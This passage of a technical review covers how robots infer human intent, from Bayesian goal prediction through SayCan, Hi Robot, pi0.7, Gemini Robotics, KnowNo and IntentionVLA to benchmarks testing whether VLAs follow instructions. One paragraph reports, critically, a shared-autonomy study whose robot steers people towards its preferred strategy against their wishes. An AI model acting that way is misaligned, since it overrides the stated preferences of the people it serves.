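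When such an assistant guesses wrong, the result is usually an unwanted web search or reminder, which the wearer can ignore. A robot that guessed wrong 45% of the time would move people's belongings when they didn't want it to.

### When the real goal is not on the list

The calculation with the cups assumes that the person wants one of them. Suppose they are reaching for a sugar bowl to the left of cup A, and the bowl isn't on the list of possible goals. Their movements fit neither cup well but fit A better than B. If each movement has a probability of 0.04 under A and 0.01 under B, the ratio is still four to one, so the probability of A still rises to 0.8 after one movement and 0.94 after two. Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the listed goals, so the result doesn't show that all of them explain the movements badly. The robot becomes more confident and takes the hand to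 the wrong object.

A designer can add an entry for "something else". In the next table, which uses invented numbers, cups A and B begin with a probability of 0.45 each and "something else" begins with 0.1. Any movement has a probability of 0.1 if the person wants something else. In the columns for a good fit, the observed movement has a probability of 0.4 if the person wants A and 0.1 if they want B. In the columns for a poor fit, these probabilities are 0.04 and 0.01.

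| Movements so far | Good fit: cup A | Good fit: something else | Poor fit: cup A | Poor fit: something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.98 | less than 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The extra entry hardly slows the robot when the person does want cup A, and when the person's goal is missing from the list, it reveals this by the third movement. The robot can then hand back full control, ask the person what they want, or add the new goal to the list after the person demonstrates it a few times.

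This remedy works only if the unlisted goal produces unusual movements. A sugar bowl directly behind cup A would not, because the best path to the bowl passes the cup. Dragan and Srinivasa found a related problem when both objects are on the list. Two objects in line with the starting point get equal support until the hand reaches the nearer one, and a slight wobble then shifts the prediction towards the farther one. They suggest giving nearer goals a higher starting probability. They also note that people make the same mistake in a crowded room, where someone heading for a friend at the back is stopped by others who think the person is approaching them.

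CASPER partly avoids false confidence because the steps in each of its plans have a fixed order. When Vinanzi and Cangelosi gave it the sequence "wash, cook", which is in none of its plans, it produced no explanation and named no goal. This doesn't help when an unlisted goal begins with the same actions as a listed one. For example, someone taking the biscuits to a plate for a guest would at first look like someone having breakfast.

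Designers can also look for failures before users encounter them. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* automatically searches for situations in which hindsight optimization performs poorly. Such a search can find arrangements of objects or ways of steering that mislead the robot, but it can't supply a goal that the designers never thought of.

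### When people do not move efficiently

The other assumption is that people take a fairly direct route to what they want. Dragan and Srinivasa watched some users move one joint of the arm at a time to make steering easier, and others swing wide around obstacles. A model based on path length treats such movements as evidence about the goal, when they reflect only the user's technique.

The error makes the software overestimate the probability of its best guess. Suppose a person's joystick control is so unsteady that each movement towards cup A is only 1.5 times as likely if they want A as if they want B. Two movements should then raise the probability of A to 0.69, but software that still uses a factor of four will calculate 0.94 and may take over. With the correct factor, it would need seven movements to reach 0.94, so a person with a tremor, who might gain most from help, would wait longest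 for it.

People also change their minds. Javdani and colleagues use a model in which the goal stays the same throughout a reach. If someone makes two movements towards cup A and then switches to cup B, it takes two movements towards B to return the probabilities to 0.5, and two more to reach 0.94 for B. After ten movements towards A, it takes ten to return to 0.5. Giving older movements less weight would speed up the switch, but the robot would hesitate more when the person's goal has not changed.

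A robot's help changes the behaviour its software is learning from. Dragan and Srinivasa found that prediction was harder when the robot helped aggressively, because users moved less precisely when it was doing most of the task. Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer as though nobody were helping, but their own participants did not. The team proposes modelling the person and the robot as two players who respond to each other, and learning a separate cost function for each user.

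Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, model how willing a person is to adapt. Their robot uses this model to guide the person towards a better strategy, sometimes against the person's preference, while trying to keep their trust. This may well finish the task sooner, but it treats a preference about how to do the task as something to overcome. For the participants who disliked losing control, that preference was part of what they wanted.

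Even a correct and confident prediction captures little of a person's intent. A probability of 0.94 for cup A doesn't indicate whether the cup is full or whether the person wants it by the handle. Someone using a joystick can add those constraints themselves by slowing down or turning the robot's hand. CASPER's robot carries out its share of the plan alone, so the plan or the knowledge base must include all such constraints before the person enters the kitchen.

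## Language instructions passed from a planning model to robot skills

Most people would rather tell a robot what they want than have it guess from how they reach. A spoken request can also include constraints that no movement reveals, such as "I'm allergic to pickles". Since 2022, many designs have handled such requests in two stages, with intent represented as ordinary text between them. A large pretrained model turns the request into a short phrase describing the next step, and a second component turns that phrase into movement.

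### SayCan

A language model's training covers kitchens in general, but not what a particular kitchen contains or what the robot in it can do. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone who has spilled a drink and asks for help. The model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one.

Their system, SayCan, therefore doesn't let the model write freely. Each of the robot's skills has a short label, such as "pick up the sponge". The software calculates how probable the language model finds each label as the next line of a plan for the request. A second network then estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed at this moment, which puts an affordance into a single number. SayCan multiplies the two:

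score = (probability that the skill fits the request) × (probability that it succeeds now)

The product rests on a simple assumption. A skill that succeeds makes progress with the first probability, and a skill that fails makes none.

Suppose no sponge is in view after the spill. In this example with invented numbers, "pick up the sponge" has a 0.6 probability of fitting the request but only a 0.1 probability of succeeding, so it scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. "Find a sponge" scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the robot looks for one. SayCan then adds "find a sponge" to the text and scores every label again. Now that a sponge is in front of the robot, "pick up the sponge" is much more likely to succeed. The cycle ends when "done" is the highest-scoring label.

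The second number estimates only whether the robot can do something. It would be high for dropping a passport in a bin, so the first number has to reflect everything the person wants. Multiplying the two can also favor an easy skill over a more suitable one. If someone asks for the glass bottle, fetching it might score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while fetching the plastic bottle beside it scores 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The robot would then bring the plastic bottle without telling the person that it had estimated a low chance of fetching the glass one.

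Ahn and colleagues gave a one-armed mobile robot 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the executions successful. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons behind them still show why the system was designed as it was.

Without the success estimates, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. Grounding plans in these estimates roughly halved the failures, but the totals don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that grounding "nearly doubles the performance". The estimates mattered most for 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, such as putting a can on the counter when part of the job was already done. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly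 with the estimates and 18% without them. A single policy that received the whole request, with no language model to break it into steps, completed none of the 101 instructions.

About two thirds of SayCan's errors came from the language model. It sometimes stopped after bringing one of two objects, and it had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". The team improved its handling of negation by having the model write an explanation before scoring the skills. For one request, the model wrote that the user wanted a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, and the robot then chose lime soda. The explanation recorded the person's intent in writing and influenced the choice of every later step.

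In their survey *Embodied AI*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) see SayCan's fixed list of actions as an obstacle to using such designs on new robots and in new places. Ahn and colleagues could add a skill to SayCan by supplying a policy, a success estimate and an example for the prompt. When they added drawer skills, the robot planned correctly for all 21 test requests but completed only a third of them.

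### Hi Robot: one model plans, another moves

A VLA accepts any phrase as a command, but it performs best on phrases like those in its training data. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) uses a planning model to send instructions to π0, a VLA built by the company Physical Intelligence. Both models start from the same pretrained model, which has 3 billion parameters (learned numbers).

The planning model receives the person's request and the camera images, and writes a subtask such as "pick up one slice of bread". The VLA receives the subtask, the images and the robot's joint positions, and produces a short sequence of movements. The VLA runs at a high rate, while the planning model runs again after one second, or immediately if the person speaks.

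This lets a person correct the robot in the middle of a movement. In one test, the robot was clearing a table and had picked up a bowl when the user said, "that's not trash". The correction changed the movement in four steps:

1. Speech recognition turned the remark into text.
2. The new text triggered the planning model at once, with the current camera images as input, so the model could work out that "that" meant the bowl.
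3. The planning model wrote a new subtask. It can also write a spoken reply, which the software plays to the user and removes before passing the subtask on.
4. The VLA used the new subtask in place of the old one, and the robot put the bowl back down.

After an interruption like "leave it alone", the user can tell the robot when to return to the earlier command. The logic-based robots that fetched books resumed unfinished activities by themselves because they stored their progress on each one.

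Shi and colleagues produced much of the planning model's training data from recordings of operators steering robots through whole tasks. They cut the recordings into pieces, mostly one to three seconds long, with labels such as "pick up the lettuce". They then gave a larger model the images and the label, and it generated a request that might have led to that action, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The planning model therefore learned to interpret requests partly from another model's guesses about what people would say. Without the generated requests, the robot ignored remarks like "this is not trash" and put pickles in a sandwich for someone who had ruled them out.

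### Hi Robot against a single model

The team tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and picking up groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running recorded how often the subtasks matched the request and the scene, and what share of the objects ended up in the right place.

π0 alone did not react to corrections. That comparison is a little unfair, because π0 had not trained on the invented requests. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a second single model on them too. It still tended to clear the whole table when the user asked for "only the yellowish things", and it did worse than Hi Robot on both measures. This is the better evidence for separating planning from movement, since both systems had the same training data. The first measure is less reliable for single models, however. They write no subtasks, so the evaluator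 had to judge from the robot's movements what it was trying to do.

Replacing Hi Robot's planning model with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model, made the robot perform worse. The original planner's subtasks were correct over 40% more often on average. GPT-4o often lost track of the context after the robot started moving, and it once issued the command "pick up bermuda triangle". GPT-4o had not been trained on the robot's data, so the result mostly supports training the planner for the job. Current general-purpose models might do better.

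When a human expert wrote the subtasks instead, π0 carried them out almost without fault, so most failures came from choosing the wrong subtask rather than from poor movement. But Shi and colleagues trained a separate planning model for each of the three tasks, which makes interpreting instructions easier than it would be in a home.

Hi Robot has no equivalent of SayCan's estimate of whether a skill will succeed. Training examples are the only source of information its planner and VLA have about each other's abilities, and Shi and colleagues suggest giving the planner more information about how well the VLA completes each command. They also think a single model could write a subtask and then act on it.

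### π0.7 and coaching by voice

Physical Intelligence's later models still use written subtasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters that receives both the overall task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the current subtask, such as "open the fridge door". A second model of the same design, or a person, supplies the subtasks.

The VLA takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute 50 small steps of movement. Most of the robots carry out 50 steps a second and switch to a new set after the first 15 or 25, so a new subtask can affect the movement within about half a second.

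Ai and colleagues also use spoken subtasks to teach. π0.7 fails when simply asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer because the job has too many unfamiliar stages. A person can talk the robot through it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then trains the planning model on the recorded instructions. In five such tasks, the robot did roughly as well without a person instructing it as with one, and nobody had to steer its arms to record new movements. Text has an advantage here because anyone who can describe the next step can correct the plan, and the robot can keep the correction for next time.

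π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on tasks that are new to a particular robot. It also follows instructions that contradict its training. In one test, the team asked it to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin, the reverse of every example it had seen. Earlier models struggled, apparently because they repeated the familiar behaviour, while π0.7 did much better.

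That is a good way to test whether the text affects the movements, but it reveals little about whether the robot has understood a person. Hardly anyone who said this at home would want their plates in the trash, so a helpful robot would check first.

### Gemini Robotics

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a similar division. A planning model called the orchestrator communicates with the user, searches for information, and breaks the task into steps. It calls the VLA as a tool, sends it instructions in ordinary language, and determines when each step is complete.

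The VLA can also write text for itself before it moves. For the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London", the instructions might develop like this:

| Written by | Text | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The user | "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" | What the user wants |
| The orchestrator | "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" | The itinerary and the weather forecast |
| The VLA | "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" | The instruction and the camera images |
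| The VLA | "move the gripper to the left" | The positions of the jacket and the gripper |

Each phrase in the third row covers a few seconds of movement. The team tested the VLA with and without this written reasoning on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour. The VLA made considerably more progress with the reasoning, probably because choosing a small step and then performing it is easier than going directly from "sort the clothes" to motor commands. The test compares two ways of running one VLA, so it doesn't measure what the orchestrator adds.

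The team says the written reasoning makes the robot easier to understand because people can read what it is about to do. This is true as long as the movements follow the text. The text is one of several inputs the VLA uses to compute its movements, so someone still has to check that the movements match the text.

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026) announced a newer planning model. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the model can work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, which removes the pauses between steps. In Google's own tests, it identified the moment when an action should end in 91.3% of cases, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size could matter much more when a robot is pouring milk than when it is packing a jacket. The model did less well at judging how far a task had progressed,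 choosing the correct band out of five 57.4% of the time.

The VLA released at the same time accepts longer instructions. ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) describes a humanoid that responded to "put the watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf" by picking up the can, walking to the shelves and placing it in the bin. SayCan would have needed several labels for this. With longer instructions, the models exchange fewer messages, but a person also has fewer chances to read the plan before the robot acts on it.

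Google's results also show that a planner can tell little from an instruction's wording about whether the robot can carry it out. With one type of hand, the humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, though the two instructions are worded almost identically. A planner needs an estimate like SayCan's, or experience with that robot, to know that the second will probably fail.

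*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version of the VLA in November 2026 and described it as more dexterous, reliable and safe.

### When the robot should ask

SayCan runs the skill with the highest score even when another skill scores nearly as high, and Ahn and colleagues found that it struggled with ambiguous references. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses similar scores to decide when the robot should ask for help. In its method, KnowNo, a language model writes several possible next actions as multiple-choice options, plus "none of these". The probability the model gives each option serves as its confidence.

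A confidence of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model is right 80% of the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep:

1. Collect N example scenarios, each with an instruction, a scene and the option that a person considers correct.
2. For each scenario, calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option.
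3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. If ε is the error rate that the designer will accept, take the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q.
4. In a new scenario, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask.

With 99 scenarios and an accepted error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.8, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.2. Someone at a table with two plates on it now says, "Take the plate away." The confidences here are invented:

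| Option | Confidence | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the plate with crumbs on it | 0.55 | Yes |
| Take the plate with half a slice of toast on it | 0.25 | Yes |
| Take both plates | 0.15 | No |
| None of these | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which plate the person means. A robot that always chose the top option would have taken the plate with crumbs and would often have been right.

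The options kept are guaranteed to include the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − ε, here 90%. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest old score. For plans with several steps, KnowNo uses the lowest confidence along the plan so that the guarantee covers the whole plan.

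The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- New scenarios must resemble the examples. A robot calibrated in a laboratory kitchen has no such guarantee in a family's home, where "the usual cup" means something that no example included.
- The list must contain a correct option, which is one reason for including "none of these".
- The person must answer the robot's question correctly.
- The robot must be able to carry out the chosen action, since the calculation covers the choice and not the movement.

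The 90% is also an average over all scenarios, so the robot could meet the target while being right almost every time about plates and wrong much more often about medicines.

A poor planner can also satisfy the guarantee, which limits wrong choices but not the number of questions. Such a planner will have low confidence in the correct options, so the threshold will be low, many options will remain, and the robot will ask for help constantly. In simulation and on real robots, Ren and colleagues reached their chosen success rates with 10–24% less human help than with the alternatives they tested.

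*Introspective Planning*, a later paper by Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fernández Fisac (2024), gives the language model worked examples that explain why a person considered a particular plan safe and suitable. The model retrieves relevant examples before it scores the options. Combined with conformal prediction, this method kept the guarantee and led to fewer unnecessary questions.

Hi Robot can also ask for clarification, but only because its training data included such replies. It has no calibrated threshold for deciding when to ask. Its software removes the spoken question before passing the subtask to the VLA, so the arm will wait for an answer only if the subtask keeps it still. Adding KnowNo's method would require the planner to compare several possible subtasks instead of writing one.

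### What a phrase leaves out

Text can name a goal, an object or a limit, but a robot's success also depends on reach, contact, geometry and force, as Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains*. Ai and colleagues make the same point about their own subtasks, since "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle.

Their main remedy is to add pictures of how the scene should look once the subtask is complete. A separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates them from the current camera images and the subtask. One picture may show the open door from the front, another the gripper around its handle. The system makes new pictures whenever the subtask changes, or after four seconds. Generating them takes 1.25 seconds even on four powerful processors. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, so for a moment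 after a correction the VLA may have the new phrase but pictures made for the old one.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 with and without the pictures:

| Test | Effect of adding pictures |
|---|---|
| Unusual descriptions, such as "the object I would use to eat soup" | Better performance |
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the training data | Essential for success |
| Talking the robot through unfamiliar kitchen tasks | Better performance |
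| Folding laundry on a robot with no laundry training | Much better performance |
| Short new tasks, such as wiping headphones | Little difference |

On the unfamiliar robot, π0.7 with pictures folded a shirt successfully 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, guiding the same robot through the task for the first time, had an 80.6% success rate. Pictures seem to help most when the phrase is hard to interpret or the robot's body calls for a different grasp, and to help little when the phrase is clear and the movement is simple.

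The prompt includes the length of the whole task, in ten-second bins on most of the robots, a quality rating from 1 to 5, and a label for whether the robot is making a mistake. These three details let the team train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to copy them. Removing all three made π0.7 worse at every task in that comparison, especially in successes per hour.

These settings represent what the company considers good performance. When the robot runs, the team always requests the highest quality, no mistakes, and a task length near the short end of those in the recordings. A person who wants the soup carried slowly would have to say so in words, because one speed for the whole task can't express "slowly until you reach the table". The prompt has no setting for force, and a picture of fingers around a tomato is a poor guide to how hard they should press.

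### Losing the reason

A subtask can also leave out why the person wanted something. In Hi Robot, the VLA receives the subtask instead of the person's request. If someone allergic to pickles asks for a cheese sandwich, the VLA receives "pick up one slice of cheese". If a slice of pickle is stuck to the cheese, nothing in that phrase indicates a problem. The planning model still has the full request and runs again a second later, so it might detect the problem, but only if the pickle is visible and the model connects it with the allergy.

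π0.7 partly answers this by giving the VLA the overall task along with the subtask. The help may be limited, because the overall task is usually a short label such as "peel vegetables", without the person's reasons or restrictions. The image model doesn't receive even that. Ai and colleagues removed the pictures, the performance settings and parts of the training data in their experiments, but not the overall task, so there is no measure of how much it contributes.

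In the suitcase example, the jacket is needed because rain is forecast in London, but the instruction to the VLA mentions neither the rain nor London. If the jacket is missing, the VLA has no basis for choosing an umbrella, so the orchestrator has to detect the failure and write a new instruction. The VLA's own written reasoning doesn't supply the reason for the jacket either. It may include why the gripper should move left, which is to get closer to the clothes, but not why the robot should pack a jacket.

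Designers could pass learned vectors instead, which have room for more detail but can't be read or corrected by people. They could also write longer subtasks. "Pick up the cup, Ana wants to drink from it" calls for a different grasp from "pick up the cup, it needs washing", since in the first case the robot should keep its fingers off the rim. An experimenter could give a VLA both versions and compare the grasps. If they were the same, the added words would help people reading the log but wouldn't change how the robot picks up the cup.

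## IntentionVLA: intent held inside a learned action model

When a planning model sends a VLA the subtask "pick up the phone", it usually doesn't pass on the person's reason for wanting the phone. *IntentionVLA* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model both to interpret indirect requests and to move the arm. In the paper's example, someone at a desk says, "I want to call my friend," without mentioning the phone or telling the robot what to do. π0, the VLA that moved the arms in Hi Robot, responded by grasping a rag.

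Chen and colleagues blame such errors on how the models are trained. Developers usually start with a model that handles images and text well, then train it only on robot movements, which weakens its ability to interpret language. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA trained this way, scored zero on all six of the team's general tests of image and text understanding. The zeros may only mean that OpenVLA no longer writes usable answers, but a robot that has to work out what people mean needs to be able to write them too. IntentionVLA beat LLaVA, an older vision-language model that doesn't control robots, on three of the six tests and lost on the other three.

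### Three kinds of written reasoning

The training data come from an everyday work setting. Software adds three kinds of written reasoning to each recording:

1. *Intention reasoning.* GPT-4o receives the request and the camera image, and explains in four steps what the person probably wants.
2. *Spatial reasoning.* The software shortens that explanation to one sentence. It adds the gripper's position in the image, a box around the target object, and the gripper's next small movement, rounded into one of 16 bins.
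3. *Compact reasoning.* A short line has the form "move <direction> to <object>". Until the gripper holds something, the object is the thing to pick up. After that, it is the place where the thing should go, such as a person's hand.

No person writes any of this, so IntentionVLA learns GPT-4o's interpretation of what people want. Hi Robot's planner similarly learned from requests that another model had generated.

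Training has two stages. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family learns to produce text about the person's intent, the positions of the gripper and the goal, and action tokens, which are codes for small movements. In the second, the team freezes this model and trains a separate action module to move the arm. Freezing keeps the movement training from damaging the reasoning. Freezing made little difference to the success rate, which averaged 45% with the model frozen and 41.7% when the team trained both parts together. Chen and colleagues say the frozen version moved more smoothly, though.

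### From a remark to a movement

At run time, "I want to call my friend" leads to a movement as follows:

1. The model receives the request and the current camera image.
2. It writes the short line, such as "move forward right to phone", within 0.2 seconds. It skips the longer explanations used in training.
3. It processes the image, the request and the short line together with a set of learned queries. A query is a list of numbers that collects information from the network's internal state, and training determines what it collects.
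4. A small network called the connector converts the results into a form that the action module can use.
5. The action module starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps, a method called diffusion, until a short series of movements remains. Each movement consists of seven numbers, three for position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper.
6. The robot moves, and the cycle starts again with a new image. Once the gripper holds the phone, the short line names the person's hand instead.

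Unlike in Hi Robot, the model that computes the movement still receives the person's own sentence as input. The arm could therefore, in principle, hand over a phone differently to someone who wants to make a call than to someone who wants to charge it.

The short line leaves out the purpose of the request. The requests "I want to call my friend" and "My phone is out of battery" both begin with a movement to the phone, and their lines differ only once the robot has picked it up and needs a destination. The fixed wording cannot express a question or a refusal, so if there are two phones on the desk, the line has to name one. Because the model works from the current image and the request, it interprets the request again in every cycle. It has no separate record of a commitment that another program could inspect or cancel.

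### Direct and indirect requests

Chen and colleagues tested the model with a small robot arm and one camera in an office. Each scene contained five objects, only two of which were relevant to the request. The six tasks included putting a marker in a hand and putting a phone on a charger. The robot attempted each task ten times with a direct request and ten times with an indirect one. The tests used a model hand, except for the last two described below.

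Of the three rival systems, CogACT and π0 turn images and words directly into movements, while ECoT first writes out a long chain of reasoning. All three had indirect requests in their training data as well.

| Test | Trials per system | CogACT | π0 | ECoT | IntentionVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 60 | 41.7% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 48.3% |
| Indirect requests from the training data | 60 | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 45.0% |
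| New indirect requests | 60 | not tested | 8.3% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| New requests with unfamiliar objects | 30 | not tested | 6.7% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| Phone to a real hand, held still | 10 | not tested | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Phone to a real hand that moves once | 10 | not tested | 0% | 0% | 30% |

With direct requests, IntentionVLA succeeded 29 times out of 60 and CogACT 25, which is too close to show that either is better. With indirect requests, IntentionVLA succeeded 27 times and π0, the next best, 12 times, a much more convincing gap.

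IntentionVLA's average includes one large failure. The model succeeded in nine of ten trials when told to "put the phone on the charger", but in only three of ten when told "My phone is out of battery", one fewer than π0. It may have learned to default to a hand as the destination, since five of the six tasks end at one, but the published results don't include where the phone ended up.

The team removed one kind of reasoning at a time from the training data to see which kinds mattered. Success with familiar indirect requests fell from 45% to 28.3% without the intention reasoning, to 31.7% without the spatial reasoning and to 28.3% without the short lines. Success with the remark about the battery stayed at 30% in every version. Explanations of what people want therefore seem to have helped with several tasks, but not with the battery remark, where the direct and indirect results differed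 most.

IntentionVLA had a third fewer successes on the same six tasks when the instructions were reworded, so it had partly learned particular sentences. When the objects were also unfamiliar, it succeeded in 6 of 30 trials. Chen and colleagues say it consistently beat the other two models in these trials, but on one of the three tasks it tied with ECoT, at one success each.

These percentages also reflect both understanding and dexterity, because a trial counted as a failure if the phone slipped. IntentionVLA failed more than half of the direct requests, which required no inference about intent, so many of its failures on indirect requests may be poor grasps. Recording which object the arm reached for first would separate misunderstandings from poor grasps.

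The short line saved time, as intended. IntentionVLA took an average of 0.72 seconds to compute its movements, compared with 3.41 seconds for ECoT and 0.08 seconds for π0. ECoT never got the phone to the moving hand, presumably because the hand had moved by the time ECoT finished reasoning. π0 was the fastest but always grasped the wrong object.

### Learned vectors between layers

The action module receives all its information about the scene and the request from the connector as vectors, or lists of numbers. Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1, two systems for humanoid robots announced in 2025, also use learned vectors to connect a large vision-language model to a network that produces movement. They run the movement network much more often than the large model, so the robot can correct its balance or grip many times before the next vector arrives. IntentionVLA runs its parts in sequence,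 so each new set of movements has to wait for the large model.

A vector can carry physical detail that a phrase leaves out, such as an approach slightly from the left, at a certain height, with the wrist turned a few degrees. It can also encode more than one possibility, such as a target that is probably the phone but possibly the charger beside it, whereas a phrase would usually have to name one.

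People can't read these vectors because training adjusts the network until its movements resemble the recorded ones, without giving the individual numbers a meaning. The information that the target is a phone may be spread over hundreds of numbers, each of which also contributes to something else, and a second training run would probably encode it differently.

Researchers can partly decode a vector by training another network to predict something from it, such as the target object. If the predictions are good, the vector contains that information. The arm's movement may still not depend on it, and researchers can test this only by changing the vector and watching the arm.

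The interface also affects how easily a system can be changed or corrected. Shi and colleagues could replace Hi Robot's planner with GPT-4o because the two layers communicated in English. A new model in front of IntentionVLA's action module would produce vectors that the module had never trained on, so at least the connector would have to be retrained. Users cannot edit the vectors either, so if the robot misunderstands, they have to rephrase the request and see whether the arm does something different.

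IntentionVLA's short line gives people a partial view of how the robot interprets a request. If the line contains "rag" when someone has asked to make a call, a bystander can stop the arm. But the movement may not match the line, as with the text that Gemini Robotics 1.5 writes for itself. Replacing "phone" with "rag" in the line while keeping the request the same would show how strongly the line controls the arm. Chen and colleagues showed that the short lines help by removing them from training, but they don't report this more direct test.

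### Whether the instruction controls the movement

All of this assumes that a VLA's movements depend on what the person said. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on ten VLAs, some of them variants of one another. It started from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, on which most of these models succeeded more than 85% of the time. It then varied one factor at a time, such as the camera position, the lighting, the arm's starting pose or the wording of the instruction, to produce a benchmark of 10,030 tasks.

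A language model rewrote the instructions by making them longer and chattier, replacing object names with common-sense descriptions, or changing how much reasoning they required. The next table gives success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Original tasks | Reworded instruction | Changed camera view |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 1.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 61.0% | 15.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
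| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

Rewording lowered success by 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest effect of the seven kinds of change. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models coped with new wording because they paid little attention to any wording. A rewording test can't settle this, since a robot that understands the new sentence and a robot that ignores it will both succeed. Two further tests can separate them:

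| Change | Robot that follows instructions | Robot that ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Same request in other words | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| No instruction | Can't tell which task to do, unless the scene allows only one | Succeeds |
| Request for another object in the scene | Fetches the new object | Fetches the old object |

OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without the instruction as with it on the suite of tasks that vary the object. When the team changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" in the same scene, success fell almost to zero across the models, and the arms usually still reached for the soup. The models did depend on vision, since success also fell to nearly zero when the team blacked out every camera image.

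They also depended on objects being where they had been in training. Extra objects on the table reduced performance only slightly for several of the models, while moving the target caused a large drop. The models had apparently learned something closer to "in this scene, reach there" than to "find the soup".

Fei and colleagues conclude that almost all the models ignore their instructions, which is a stronger claim than their results support. OpenVLA succeeded about two thirds less often when its instructions were reworded, which wouldn't have happened if it ignored them. It seems instead to depend on the exact phrasing it was trained on. In a kitchen, a robot that ignores instructions does the usual thing whatever a person asks, while one that depends on exact phrasing works only if the person remembers the right words.

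*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* helps to explain when a robot can do without language. For *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic command such as "do something" and ran a modified version of π0. It still succeeded in 62.5% of trials on average:

- 96.2% in LIBERO-Object
- 79.0% in LIBERO-Spatial
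- 69.4% in LIBERO-Long
- 5.4% in LIBERO-Goal

The tasks in LIBERO-Goal share the same objects in the same arrangement, so the image doesn't show which task the person wants. In the other suites, a model can often recognise the scene and repeat the movement that went with it. This doesn't fit well with Fei and colleagues' report that removing the instruction caused a significant drop only in the long tasks, which they attribute to long tasks needing more guidance. The studies used different models and replacement text, which may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, a robot can complete more than half of LIBERO without being told what to do, so a high score is weak evidence of understanding.

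The training data may be as much at fault as the design of the models. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training sets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique. If a scene nearly always comes with the same instruction, a network can reduce its training error without learning what the instruction means. *LangGap* also describes LIBERO-PRO, a second set of altered LIBERO tasks, which varies the objects, their positions, the instructions and the surroundings. The models proved fragile on these tasks too. None of the established benchmarks that *LangGap* reviews forces a model to rely on language.

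More varied training does not automatically fix this. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied recordings. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera views, but only from 81.0% to 85.8% with reworded instructions. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is better evidence that training can make a VLA follow instructions that go against its habits, because it put the dishes in the trash when told to.

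Results from 2026 are higher but raise the same difficulty. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer model, ABot-M0, succeeded in 96.75% of the original LIBERO trials and 80.03% of the altered tasks, without training on the alterations. It succeeded in 83.86% of trials with reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* cautions that these figures don't show that the model understands every variation in language.

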